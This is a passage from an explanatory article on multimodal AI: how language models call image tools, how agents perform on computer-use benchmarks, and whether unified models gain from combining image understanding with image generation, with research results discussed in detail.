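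Some structures remain harder than others even with this kind of practice. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) followed models as they learned Countdown. The models learned to use arrangements of operations they hadn't seen in training, and they mastered balanced ones before deeply nested ones. They still had trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)). This is probably because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the part in brackets.

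Networks can therefore learn to combine skills, contrary to the combination claim, but learning the skills separately is often not enough. Most of the controlled experiments on reinforcement learning used fairly small models and artificial problems, because researchers need to know exactly what a model has practised. That makes it hard to say how often the largest models can combine skills without relevant practice. Their training covers so many combinations that a new one is difficult to identify.

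## How does a language model combine image understanding and generation by calling tools?

A language model that was not trained to generate images can combine image understanding with image generation by calling an image generator as a tool. Researchers built the first well-known systems of this kind in late 2022 and early 2023, around language models that could neither process nor generate images.

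### The tool-calling loop

A language model outputs only tokens, so it can't run another program by itself. The harness does that for it, in a loop with four steps:

1. The harness adds a description of each tool to the prompt. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, gave every tool a name, a note on when to use it, the format of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes an example.
2. The model writes a call in a format that software can read, such as JSON, a common way of writing labelled data as text.
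3. The harness reads the call and runs the tool, which can be another neural network or an ordinary program. The language model does nothing in the meantime.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's context as tokens. The model then either writes another call or answers the user.

In symbols, if hₜ is everything in the model's context after t calls, then

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

oₜ = F(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

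Here π is the language model, aₜ is the call it writes, F stands for the tools and oₜ is the result. The weights of π stay the same throughout, so engineers can add a tool by describing it in the prompt and connecting the program. Developers now also train models to use tools well.

### The piano request, call by call

Suppose a current model that accepts images has two tools. One crops and enlarges part of an image, and the other edits an image according to written instructions. A successful run of the piano request might go like this:

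| Step | What the controller does | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the door, the window and the furniture in the photo, but can't make out what is behind the sofa | |
| 2 | Calls the crop tool on that area | Cuts the area out and enlarges it |
| 3 | Recognises a radiator and chooses the bookcase wall for the piano instead | |
| 4 | Writes an instruction for the image editor | Produces every pixel of the new picture |
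| 5 | Compares the picture with the photo, finds that the piano covers part of the doorway and writes a corrected instruction | Produces a second picture |
| 6 | Judges that the second picture meets the request and replies to the user | |

The call in step 4 could be as simple as this:

`{"tool": "edit_image", "image": "room.png", "instruction": "Move the bookcase to the left of the window and put an upright piano in its place. Change nothing else."}`

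The controller determines that the piano should replace the bookcase, and the editor determines what the piano looks like. If the instruction mentions only the left-hand wall, the editor also determines where along the wall the piano goes. The editor might also change the rug's pattern by accident. The controller can detect this and call the editor again to correct it, but it can't edit the image itself.

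### VisProg and ViperGPT

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, presented VisProg, a system in which GPT-3 planned the whole job in advance by writing a short program. The prompt contained a few instructions, each with a program that the researchers had written by hand, followed by the new instruction. An interpreter then ran GPT-3's program line by line, using 20 modules. A program to put a piano where the sofa stands would look roughly like this:

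`objects = Seg(photo)`

`sofa = Select(photo, objects, 'sofa')`

`result = Replace(photo, sofa, 'upright piano')`

The program's first line divides the photo into objects, the second picks out the sofa, and the third has an image generator paint a piano in its place. GPT-3 wrote its programs without seeing the image, so it could plan to replace a sofa but could not check whether the room contained one or whether the piano would fit better elsewhere.

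Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on 107 editing instructions and judged 59.8% of the results correct. They ignored visual flaws in a replaced object if the picture had the right content. Each line of a VisProg program produced its own output, so they could trace failures to particular steps. In image editing, a major source of error was the module that selects the object. In answering questions about images, the most common cause of error was a wrong program from GPT-3, which affected 16% of the cases they examined.

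*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, to plan by writing ordinary Python. Codex received a specification of each tool's inputs, outputs and purpose, with examples of use, but not the tool's code. One question asked how many muffins each child in a photo could have if the split was to be fair. Codex wrote a program that used a vision model to find the muffins and the children, then divided the number of muffins (eight) by the number of children (two). Python did the division, but the idea that a fair split means dividing came from Codex. ViperGPT's vision tools only interpreted images, so the system couldn't have drawn the piano.

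Both papers compare the whole system with one of its own tools working alone, which helps to isolate what the program adds. On GQA, a test of questions that need several steps, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the network it used for simple visual questions. VisProg's best score on a sample of GQA was 50.5%, compared with 47.8% for its question-answering module. On a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, ViperGPT scored 72.0, compared with 55.0 for its object detector alone. The programs therefore added something, but the gains on GQA were small, and the best network trained specifically for that test scored 72.1%. Some of ViperGPT's larger gain in finding objects may come from a second vision model that it used to check matches.

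### Visual ChatGPT

In Visual ChatGPT, an OpenAI text model could call any of 22 vision tools, one at a time, through a component called the Prompt Manager, which turned all information about the images into text. When a user uploaded a photo, the software saved it under a unique filename and added a made-up exchange to the conversation, in which the user gave the filename and the system confirmed receipt. The language model never received the photo itself. It got information about the photo's contents only by calling a captioning or question-answering tool, so it had no access to details that the tools' answers left out.

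In one example, the user uploads a picture of a yellow flower and asks for a cartoon of a red flower with the same depth. The system first calls a tool that estimates how far away each part of the picture is, then one that generates a red flower to fit those distances, and finally one that turns the result into a cartoon. Each new filename records the operation and the source image, so the language model can keep track of images it can't take as input.

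Wu and colleagues illustrated the system with a 16-round conversation and many shorter examples. These are good evidence that a text-only model could coordinate image understanding and generation, but Wu and colleagues reported no accuracy figures, so readers cannot tell how often the results were right.

### HuggingGPT's plans and failures

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, provided some of the missing measurements. Their system connected a language model to the networks that developers share on the website Hugging Face, and it worked in four stages:

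- Task planning: the language model divides the request into tasks from a list of 24 types. For each task it writes an entry in JSON with the type, an identifying number, the inputs and the earlier tasks whose results it needs.
- Model selection: the software shortlists popular networks of the right type, and the language model picks one from their descriptions.
- Task execution: the software runs the chosen networks and passes results from earlier tasks to later ones.
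- Response generation: the language model turns the collected results into a reply.

The planning was often wrong. Human experts wrote plans for 46 complex requests, and GPT-4 matched them on 41.4% of the requests that needed a simple sequence of tasks and 58.3% of those with branches. GPT-3.5 matched them on 18.2% and 20.8%. When a request needed only one task, GPT-3.5 chose the right type 52.6% of the time, judged against GPT-4's choices. All these scores cover only the types of task, so a plan could count as correct even if it sent the wrong image to a tool.

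The whole system did better than these scores suggest when three experts judged its work on 130 other requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, 91.2% of the plans could run, 78.5% were reasonable, and 63.1% of the final results satisfied the request. The experts' ratings were probably higher because a request can have several good plans, and comparing plans with one answer key counts most of the good ones as wrong. The researchers built the 130 requests from tasks on Hugging Face's list, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the system handles requests for which no suitable tool exists.

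Beyond these tests, Shen and colleagues relied on selected examples, which are their only evidence on audio and video. Even these examples contain mistakes. In one, the user asks for a new picture based on an outline of some animals and the words "a photo of a zoo". The system's reply wrongly describes the task as turning the words into an outline. The controller had not processed either picture, so it had little chance of catching the error.

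### Models that work on images while they reason

Current controllers can take in images directly, and many also use image tools while reasoning. A model that encodes a large photo only once can miss small details, such as the text on a distant sign, but it can look again more closely by cropping and enlarging the sign. *Walk the Talk* (2026) traces this approach, usually called "thinking with images", to the success of OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, and lists DeepEyes and Thyme among the systems that followed.

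The name now covers several different methods. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) distinguishes models that call tools to zoom, rotate or detect objects from unified models that draw or edit pictures themselves as a scratchpad. Because drawing is slow, other methods skip the picture and do the intermediate work in the network's internal representations.

A model can also call an image generator to help it understand a problem. In REIMAGIN, a system described in *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026), the controller can crop, overlay and subtract images with Python code, or write an instruction for a generator. The new image becomes part of the controller's input for the next turn. REIMAGIN applies this to spatial questions and visual puzzles, where the final answer may contain no picture. Visual Sketchpad, a 2024 system, relied on a fixed set of specialist networks for jobs such as estimating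 depth. A generator that follows written instructions can do many of these jobs, so the controller has fewer tools to choose from but must work out what picture would help.

An assistant that generates pictures with a unified multimodal model may look the same to a user as one that calls a separate generator, because both take the photo of the room and return a picture with a piano in it.

A model that calls image tools may not need them. *S1-VL* (2026) reports that training data for reasoning with image tools often contain redundant operations and uninformative intermediate images. A model trained on such data can learn to crop images routinely without learning when cropping is useful. One way to test whether the tools help is to give the model the same questions with and without them. *SenseNova-MARS* (2025) makes this comparison for models that can crop images and search the web for similar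 ones.

### OSWorld 2.0

In the hardest tests of multimodal tool use, a model operates a computer, receiving screenshots and responding with clicks, keystrokes or code. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, consists of 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model must complete an expense claim by following a policy document, matching receipts with bank records, finding an employee's details in an old report and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. Thirty of the jobs involve substantial editing of images, video, audio or 3D models, so the model must both interpret and change media.

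The benchmark has two scores. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the binary score is the percentage of jobs in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Jobs have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints would get a partial score of 96% for that job and a binary score of zero.

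In June 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it averaged about 43% on the jobs it did not complete. The same model scored 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld, in which the median job takes a person about two minutes. Length also matters within the new benchmark, where the models that XLANG Lab compared by job length completed none of the jobs that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

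OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, not the share of jobs that Astra fully completed, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't include. The nearest June figure is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, but Astra was tested on a later version of the test and only on the jobs that work without internet access. On that subset, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, so Astra's lead over Opus 5 is small.

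*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can both call ready-made tools and operate the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that combine the screen with code, a command line and a browser, and Agents' Last Exam, which has over a thousand tasks from 55 professional subfields. OpenAI reports scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for Astra and 55.5% for Opus 5.

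A high score on a computer-use test isn't always evidence of good vision. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld need only a text terminal, and that agents can replace much of the screen work with scripts in another 30%. On the same OSWorld 2.0 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen.

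### What the controller contributes

HuggingGPT's human evaluation gives the clearest evidence that planning depends on the language model rather than the tools. Every language model tested as the controller could call the networks on Hugging Face, but the success rate was 63.1% with GPT-3.5, 15.6% with Vicuna-13b and 6.9% with Alpaca-13b. The two weaker models often failed at the planning stage, so better image networks would have helped them little.

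Planning an unfamiliar series of calls is reasoning over several tasks, because the controller has to know what each tool is for, put the calls in a workable order and give each one the right input, all in response to one request. This counts against both the single-request claim and the combination claim, at least for the planning. The evidence is stronger when the plan is less familiar. VisProg's prompt included a program for replacing a red car with a blue one, and only a few words of it need to change to replace a sofa with a piano. The jobs in OSWorld 2.0 are much better evidence, since Opus 4.8 made an average of 482 tool calls per job in its best run, and its training data are very unlikely to have contained those sequences in full.

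The image generator produces the pixels, so if engineers replaced it with a better one, the pictures would improve without the controller learning anything. Gupta and Kembhavi similarly estimated that a better question-answering module could raise the performance of their system, VisProg, on pairs of images by up to 24%. Handling the piano request is therefore good evidence that a tool-using system's language model can plan, whether or not the system as a whole deserves credit for the picture.

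### Unfamiliar tools

A controller with general capability should be able to use a tool it has only read about. Shen and colleagues tested something close to this by changing how many types of task the examples in the prompt covered. GPT-3.5 chose the right task for 43.3% of single-task requests when the examples covered two types and 52.8% when they covered ten. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, going from 65.6% to 67.5%, but GPT-4 had written the answer key for these requests, so its scores partly measure agreement with itself. The examples mattered more for complicated plans, as GPT-3.5's score on requests with branches rose from 43.4 to 64.2.

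The prompt listed all 24 types by name, and most of the names, such as translation and object detection, are common in text about AI. The models could evidently use many tools without a demonstration, but they had already learned what such tools do.

Wu and colleagues found that a tool's description mattered more than the example. When they removed the tool's name, the language model guessed names until one worked or the system reported an error. When they removed the note on when to use the tool, the model confused changing a picture's style with replacing an object. Without the input format, it supplied the wrong inputs. It could still use the right tool without the example. Wu and colleagues gave only one illustration of each case and did not measure the differences.

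OSWorld 2.0 comes closer to testing new tools. It includes 31 websites that XLANG Lab built or recreated for the benchmark and 22 jobs that require the agent to follow a tutorial. The agents can't have practised on those exact sites, although the email, banking and chat services resemble real ones. XLANG Lab's researchers concluded that agents usually failed for reasons other than basic use of the screen or coding. The agents could operate most of these programs but had trouble keeping track of a long job.

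### Recovering from a tool's error

A controller can respond to an error message fairly easily because the message is part of its input, but a plausible wrong result from a tool is harder to handle. Visual ChatGPT had no dependable way to check whether a picture matched the request, and Wu and colleagues left a self-correction module to future work. HuggingGPT planned every task before it ran any of them, so a bad result from the first tool couldn't change the rest of the plan. Shen and colleagues pointed out that planning step by step is also risky because one wrong prediction can send a system into an endless loop.

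In VisProg, people corrected failures by looking at the intermediate results, working out which step had failed and rewording the instruction. This raised the share of correct edits from 59.8% to 66.4%. For example, adding the word "table" to an instruction could help the system select the right object. A current controller can look at the intermediate images and reword the instruction itself, as in step 5 of the piano run.

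The evidence from 2026 suggests that agents seldom correct their mistakes on long jobs. XLANG Lab's researchers sorted the agents' activity into categories and found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the budget for every model. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The models failed to complete most of the jobs and often skipped the checks that would have revealed their errors, so the low share probably doesn't mean that they made few mistakes. The share doesn't measure how often attempted repairs worked.

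Sometimes an agent has the relevant information but doesn't act on it. In an audio-mixing job, one agent saw that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files, and the disk filled up.

Switching methods can be a sensible response to an error, but it can also contribute to failure. MiniMax M3 spent 24% of its effort switching between code and the screen without settling on either, and it scored zero on 45% of the jobs. GPT-5.5, which mostly kept to code, scored zero on 19%. XLANG Lab analysed only one run per model, and GPT-5.5 is also stronger in other ways, so the switching may be a symptom of M3's failures more than their cause.

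## Can one network both interpret and produce images, and does each ability help the other?

In the tool-using version of the piano request, the controller chose where the piano should go and a separate editor drew it. A unified multimodal model does both jobs itself. Developers have released dozens of these models since 2024, so one network can learn both to interpret images and to produce them. It is much less clear whether learning either ability makes a network better at the other.

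### How unified models produce images

The simplest design treats a picture as another kind of text. An image tokenizer, itself a small neural network, divides the picture into patches and replaces each patch with the closest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. The model then learns to predict these entries in the same way as it predicts words:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Some of the tokens xᵢ stand for pieces of text and others for image patches. To produce an image, the model generates patch tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works this way. The design's weakness is that the tokens are coarse. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels takes 6,144 bits to store in full colour, but a token from a codebook of 16,384 entries carries only 14 bits, so the decoder has to fill in the rest with plausible detail.

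A second design predicts text token by token but produces images by diffusion or by flow matching, a close relative of it. In flow matching, the training software mixes a picture x with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·x

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. If a pixel's brightness is 0.8 and its noise value is 0.2, then at t = 0.5 the network receives 0.5 and should predict 0.6. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly moves it a small distance in the predicted direction. All the patches of the new picture can influence each other at every step, whereas a text token depends only on what came before it. BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, and Show-o2 both combine text prediction with flow matching.

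Engineers also have to decide which weights the two jobs share. Every token can go through the same weights, or each layer can have two sets, with the software sending each token to one or the other. Even with two sets, the tokens share attention, the operation through which each token takes in information from others. A patch of the new picture can therefore still depend on the words of the request and on the original photograph.

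Some models that researchers call unified are closer to tool-using systems, because a language model passes its internal representations through a small adapter to a separate image generator. In *Reversing the Flow*, Tong, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that this separation limits how much the two parts can learn from each other. Benchmarks often include both these models and single networks that interpret and produce images.

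### Meaning and detail

A model can tell that a room contains a piano without encoding the wood grain or the pattern of the rug, but it needs both details to redraw the room. Many unified models therefore use two image encoders. The encoder for understanding typically learned by matching pictures with captions, so it preserves the kinds of things captions mention. The one for generation learned by compressing and rebuilding pictures, which required it to preserve fine detail.

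Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, measured this difference in six unified models. They used 2,084 pairs of images that differed in one small respect, such as an object, a colour, the number of objects or a position. For each pair they also made a control image, with an equally large pixel change in the same place that left the meaning unchanged. They compared how strongly the features on each side of the model responded to the meaningful change and to the control.

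The features for generation were more sensitive to meaningful changes in all 24 combinations of model and type of change. They also often responded strongly to changes that the features for understanding missed. The advantage was smallest for counting and shrank in every case when the researchers shuffled blocks of the image, so it depends partly on information about where things are in the image.

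A unified model can hold useful visual information that it doesn't use when it answers questions. Ru and colleagues added a module that lets the text side look up the generation features, and trained it with three models. Models trained with the module beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in all 15 comparisons. On VStar-Bench, a test of small visual details, BAGEL scored 47.12 with the module and 39.27 with ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison models had no added module of similar size, so extra capacity may explain some of the gain. BAGEL's need for the module suggests that training one network on both tasks doesn't automatically make each side's information available to the other.

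### Does the model know the same things in text and in pictures?

In 2023 Peter West and colleagues described a gap in the opposite direction, which they called the generative AI paradox. Models could produce text and images better than most people could, yet did worse than people at answering questions about such work. People can usually understand such work before they can produce it. But the image tests used one model to draw and others to answer, so they couldn't show whether the gap exists within a single network.

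Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* with GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer in either text or a picture. For example, the model might have to name or draw the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. Another question shows three ducks and two birds, and the model has to swap the numbers. GPT-5 mini graded the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample.

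Unified models usually did better in text. On the questions about world knowledge, some of the results were:

| Model | Right in text | Right in a picture | Right in both | Expected in both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2% | 35.5% | 29.9% | 30.6% |
| Emu3.5 | 60.1% | 58.3% | 47.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

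The last column is the product of the two separate success rates, which is how often a model would get a question right in both forms if the two abilities were unrelated. BAGEL and OmniGen2 come very close to this figure, so knowing that one of them can name something gives almost no information about whether it can draw it. Emu3.5 got many more questions right in both forms than chance overlap would produce, which suggests that its two abilities rely on some of the same knowledge, or at least that the same questions are hard for both. The GPT-Image-1 row is less informative because a model that is nearly always right in text has little room to depart from the expected figure.

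Wang and colleagues summarise the mismatch in a gap score from 0 to 100, where lower is better, using a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty. Across all categories, GPT-Image-1 had the lowest gap, at 50.61, and OmniGen2 the highest, at 89.47. A small gap doesn't always mean that a model is good, since one that fails in both text and pictures is also consistent. On the counting questions, no unified model got more than 25% right in text or about 15% in pictures.

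The researchers also taught three models roughly 100 new or deliberately false facts, using either text answers or pictures, then tested them in both forms. In one case, the model had to learn to treat a microwave oven as a rice cooker. Training on false facts in one form changed the model's output in that form but left its output in the other nearly unchanged. New facts carried over slightly.

That is good evidence that the two sides store some knowledge separately, but the separation may not be specific to images. Similarly, in text alone, a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

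### UniG2U-Bench

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the ability to produce images helps a model understand them. It compares 21 unified models with vision-language models, which take in images but produce only text. Where possible, it compares each unified model with the model it was built from. The benchmark's 3,000 questions, chosen because drawing might help answer them, cover 30 subtasks, including geometry, charts, optical illusions, mazes and camera movement.

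Even so, only four of the 21 unified models beat their comparison model overall. OmniGen2 scored 31.99%, compared with 34.45% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and MammothModa2 scored 29.97%, compared with 37.75% for Qwen3-VL-8B. BAGEL did beat its comparison model, by 35.84% to 33.35%. But its developers had started from a language model that couldn't take in images, so Wen and colleagues had to choose a stand-in for the comparison. BAGEL's lead may simply reflect better training data.

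Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the two objectives. They reject forgetting as an explanation because the developers also trained these models on large amounts of understanding data. That does not rule out forgetting, because the new data may have been worse than the original model's. Further training on tasks unrelated to images also often weakens some abilities, as happened when Qwen3-14B-Base learned mathematics by imitation. Researchers need to train matched networks with and without image generation to isolate interference.

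The benchmark also appears to contain at least one clerical error, since the results for JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL are identical in every category. The overall pattern is too broad to depend on one row.

Unified models did better on some spatial questions and illusions. On a selection of these, Show-o2 averaged 22.4%, compared with 17.4% for its stand-in, and BAGEL averaged 20.6%. A network that has learned to draw objects from different angles might be better at reasoning about positions. But the scores are low and come from a few subtasks chosen after the results were known, so they justify little more than testing the idea more carefully.

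### Drawing as a step in understanding

People often sketch a problem to solve it, and a unified model can try the same thing. Wen and colleagues tested this by having models draw an intermediate picture and then answer with that picture as an extra input. For puzzles with several moves, the models alternated between drawing the new state and choosing the next move.

Drawing an image first helped BAGEL on two kinds of puzzle, raising its accuracy from 2.1% to 28.1% on mazes and from 0.9% to 19.5% on sliding puzzles. Ovis-U1's accuracy fell from 13.4% to 0.3% on mazes and from 33.4% to 0.7% on sliding puzzles. Over the whole benchmark, most models did worse when they drew first. A model that draws first uses its drawing as evidence for the answer, including any mistakes in it.

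Even a convincing drawing doesn't always help. GPT-4o scored 36.0% on spatial questions by itself and 27.0% when it called OpenAI's image generator first. The drawings averaged 4.35 out of 5 for following the intended plan, although GPT-4o graded them itself.

*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) included newer closed models in a similar test. It has 2,169 problems, and some ask a model to imagine a change, such as which colour will be on top when a flat pattern folds into a cube. GPT-5.2 answered 44.8% of these correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 42.2% and BAGEL 28.2%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%.

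Liu and colleagues count drawing as harmful when a model's combined score is below the average of its separate scores for answering and drawing. By that rule, drawing harmed five of the eight models they could test, including Gemini 3 Pro, though the harm was about half a point in two cases. GPT-5.2 benefited most, by 1.2 points.

They nevertheless conclude that the two abilities clearly reinforce each other. One of their main examples is BAGEL's score of 67.9 on a task that requires finding the part of an image an instruction refers to and then editing it. That score is the average of 57.6 for finding the part and 78.1 for editing it. BAGEL did both steps fairly well, but an average can't show that either step improved the other.

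Tong and colleagues got more encouraging results by having BAGEL first edit the image to suit the question, for instance by sharpening it, zooming in or extending it past the frame. BAGEL then answered using both versions. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 62.6 to 64.9, while reasoning in words lowered it to 57.8. Better edits tended to go with larger gains, but edit quality explained only about a quarter of the variation.

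GPT-4o mini wrote the editing instructions that led to the score of 64.9. When BAGEL wrote its own, the average was 63.4, so about two-thirds of the improvement depended on GPT-4o mini. Tong and colleagues also found that the method failed with text, charts and small numbers, which BAGEL can't redraw accurately.

### Training with and without image generation

In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled comparison that the benchmarks lack. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and added the ability to take in and produce pixels without a ready-made image encoder. Such an encoder would already contain visual knowledge, so the researchers couldn't have told which skills came from their own training. They trained some networks only to understand images, others only to generate them, and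 others to do both.

One study compared three ways of sharing weights. In the first, all tokens used the language model's weights. In the second, text tokens used those weights, while all image tokens used a new visual branch. In the third, tokens for images being interpreted used the language model's weights, while tokens for images being produced used a separate branch.

| Design | Training | Reading text in images | Vision and spatial tests | Match to prompt (GenEval2) | Predicted human preference (HPSv3) |
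|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | One ability | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| All weights shared | Both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Visual branch | One ability | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Visual branch | Both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Split by task | Both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

In the rows for one ability, the understanding scores and the generation scores come from different networks.

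With all weights shared, joint training slightly improved understanding and harmed generation. The harm was mostly to how the pictures looked, and they matched their prompts about as well as before. With a separate visual branch, joint training improved generation and harmed understanding. Wu and colleagues think that the task better suited to the shared weights dominates. The language weights already hold a lot of knowledge that helps in answering questions, while a new visual branch starts without such knowledge.

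The network split by task avoided both losses. Its understanding scores match or exceed those of the best network trained only to understand, and its generation scores exceed those of both networks trained only to generate. The comparison is harder to interpret because this network was also trained to rebuild partly hidden images, which took up an additional 20% of its training mixture. Wu and colleagues also didn't train single-ability versions of it, so we can't tell from the table how much joint training helped within that design.

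Joint training also changed the networks internally. Wu and colleagues froze the networks and tested how well simple programs could use their features to classify images, mark out objects and estimate depth. With all weights shared, the network that had also learned to generate had better features for all three tasks, even though the pictures it produced had got worse. In the network with a visual branch, learning to understand brought the features of generated images closer to those of the matching text. Learning each ability therefore produced something useful for the other, but whether performance improved depended on the design.

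### Drawing diagrams to learn geometry

The same researchers then asked whether learning to generate images helps a network interpret them more when both abilities need the same knowledge. They trained the task-split network on geometry problems, with or without extra practice in drawing and editing diagrams. The extra practice raised its score on the Geometry3K problem set from 59.90 to 65.39.

That comparison alone can't show that drawing helped, because the second network also saw more diagrams. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a third network on the same additional examples, but had it describe the diagrams and edits in words instead of producing them.

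| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.90 | 72.40 | 60.13 | 71.80 |
| Plus descriptions of diagrams | 63.56 | 73.90 | 59.11 | 73.60 |
| Plus drawing of diagrams | 65.39 | 73.40 | 63.15 | 74.30 |

In the control, describing the diagrams instead of drawing them produced 3.66 of the 5.49 points of improvement on Geometry3K, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't require drawing. The remaining 1.83 points represent 11 of the test's 601 problems, a difference that could easily be luck. On PGPS9K, a second set of geometry problems, describing worked slightly better than drawing. The best evidence for drawing comes from MathVerse, where drawing raised the score by about three points and describing lowered it by one. Overall, drawing seems to have helped somewhat more than describing, but much less than the headline improvement suggests.

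A second experiment used vector graphics, which are pictures stored as code that describes their shapes. One task was to write the code for a picture, and the other was to produce the picture from the code. Training on both tasks raised the score from 80.64 to 81.70 for writing code and from 80.21 to 86.52 for producing pictures. The two tasks used the same 359,000 pairs of code and pictures, so the gain didn't come from seeing new pictures. The jointly trained network was also better at answering questions about how a picture would look when it was given only the picture's code.

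In the third experiment, both kinds of task involved three-dimensional space. The understanding tasks covered depth and viewpoint, while the generation tasks included drawing a scene after the camera had moved. Joint training raised the average over nine understanding tests from 57.15 to 59.01 and improved every measure of generation. But the joint network also trained on additional scenes, and this experiment had no control like the one for geometry, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

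Wu and colleagues also found that a unified model did better than a matched pipeline at edits that require reasoning. This result is relevant to the case for end-to-end training.

### Image generators that do vision tasks

If producing images requires knowledge that also helps in interpreting them, networks trained mainly to produce images should gain some ability to interpret them. To draw a chair half behind a table, a generator needs some internal record of which object is in front and where its outline runs. That information is also useful for estimating depth or marking out objects.

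In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Veo 3, a video generator, could mark out objects, detect edges and solve simple mazes when given a picture and a written instruction, although its developers hadn't built it for those tasks. It answered with video, for example by showing an object travel through the maze. Wu and colleagues cite work by Gabeur and colleagues (2026) as evidence that training on image and video generation produces features that transfer to many vision tasks with little or no further training.

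These results fit the finding that learning to generate improved a network's internal features. They are also evidence against the learning claim, since a network trained for one purpose turned out to be capable of several others. They are weaker evidence that unified models benefit in practice, because a generator can have good information about depth that a unified model never uses in its text answers. Ru and colleagues tried to fix this problem.

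### What this means for the learning and combination claims

The learning claim is false even for tasks as different as answering questions in text and producing pictures, because unified models learn to do both. The stricter version, that a network must lose some of its old abilities whenever it gains a new one, has some support from UniG2U-Bench and from two of Wu and colleagues' three designs. But their task-split network did at least as well as the single-ability networks on nearly all the measures they reported. A network may therefore need some specialised weights to avoid the losses. That restricts how engineers should build it, which is a much weaker conclusion than the critics drew.

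The evidence that one network can combine the two abilities is more mixed. BAGEL can follow an instruction by finding the relevant part of an image and editing it, and it can solve some mazes by repeatedly drawing the position and choosing a move. Both tasks require understanding and generation together, but BAGEL doesn't combine them reliably. On GapEval's reasoning questions, it was right 35.7% of the time when answering in text and only 5.4% when answering in pictures, so it often failed to draw answers that it could evidently work out. If asked to rearrange a room's furniture to fit a piano, a network like this could succeed, but it might also describe a sensible layout and draw a different one.

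Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 20 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues' network started from a language model with only 1.7 billion. Results from small models can refute a claim of impossibility, but they are much less reliable as evidence of a limit, because interference between the two tasks may shrink or disappear in larger networks. Nobody has published a controlled comparison like Wu and colleagues' at the scale of a leading commercial model.

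The closed models are better at combining understanding with generation. GPT-5.2 scored 71.3 overall on *Unison* and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.8, while BAGEL, the best open model, scored 53.2. On GapEval's reasoning questions, the entry for GPT-Image-1 answered correctly in pictures 56.1% of the time, about ten times as often as BAGEL. But these scores don't show whether a single network does both jobs, and OpenAI and Google haven't published enough about their systems for outsiders to know. Wang and colleagues' illustrations pair text from GPT-5 mini with pictures from GPT-Image-1.

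## Does a pipeline of separate models do as well as one model trained for the whole job?

If a unified model can describe a sensible place for the piano and then draw it somewhere else, engineers might get better results by having one model plan the picture and another draw it. A pipeline like this can use the best available model for each job. But mistakes and omissions in one model's output carry over to the next.

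### Accumulated errors and lost information

Suppose a pipeline has three stages, which identify the furniture, choose a place for the piano and draw the new room. If each stage is right 90% of the time, and if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the pipeline succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Real pipelines can do better than that. If the same cluttered photos cause errors at every stage, the failures overlap and fewer requests fail in total. A checker also helps. Suppose it catches half of each stage's errors, never rejects correct output, and lets the stage try once more with the same 90% chance of success. Each stage is then right 94.5% of the time, and the pipeline about 84%.

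The same arithmetic applies to a single network, which also has to identify, choose and draw. End-to-end training doesn't remove these steps, though it may make errors rarer or make the later steps less sensitive to them.

Loss of information is more specific to pipelines. Let X be the photo, C a caption of it and Y the new picture. If the drawing network receives only the caption, then

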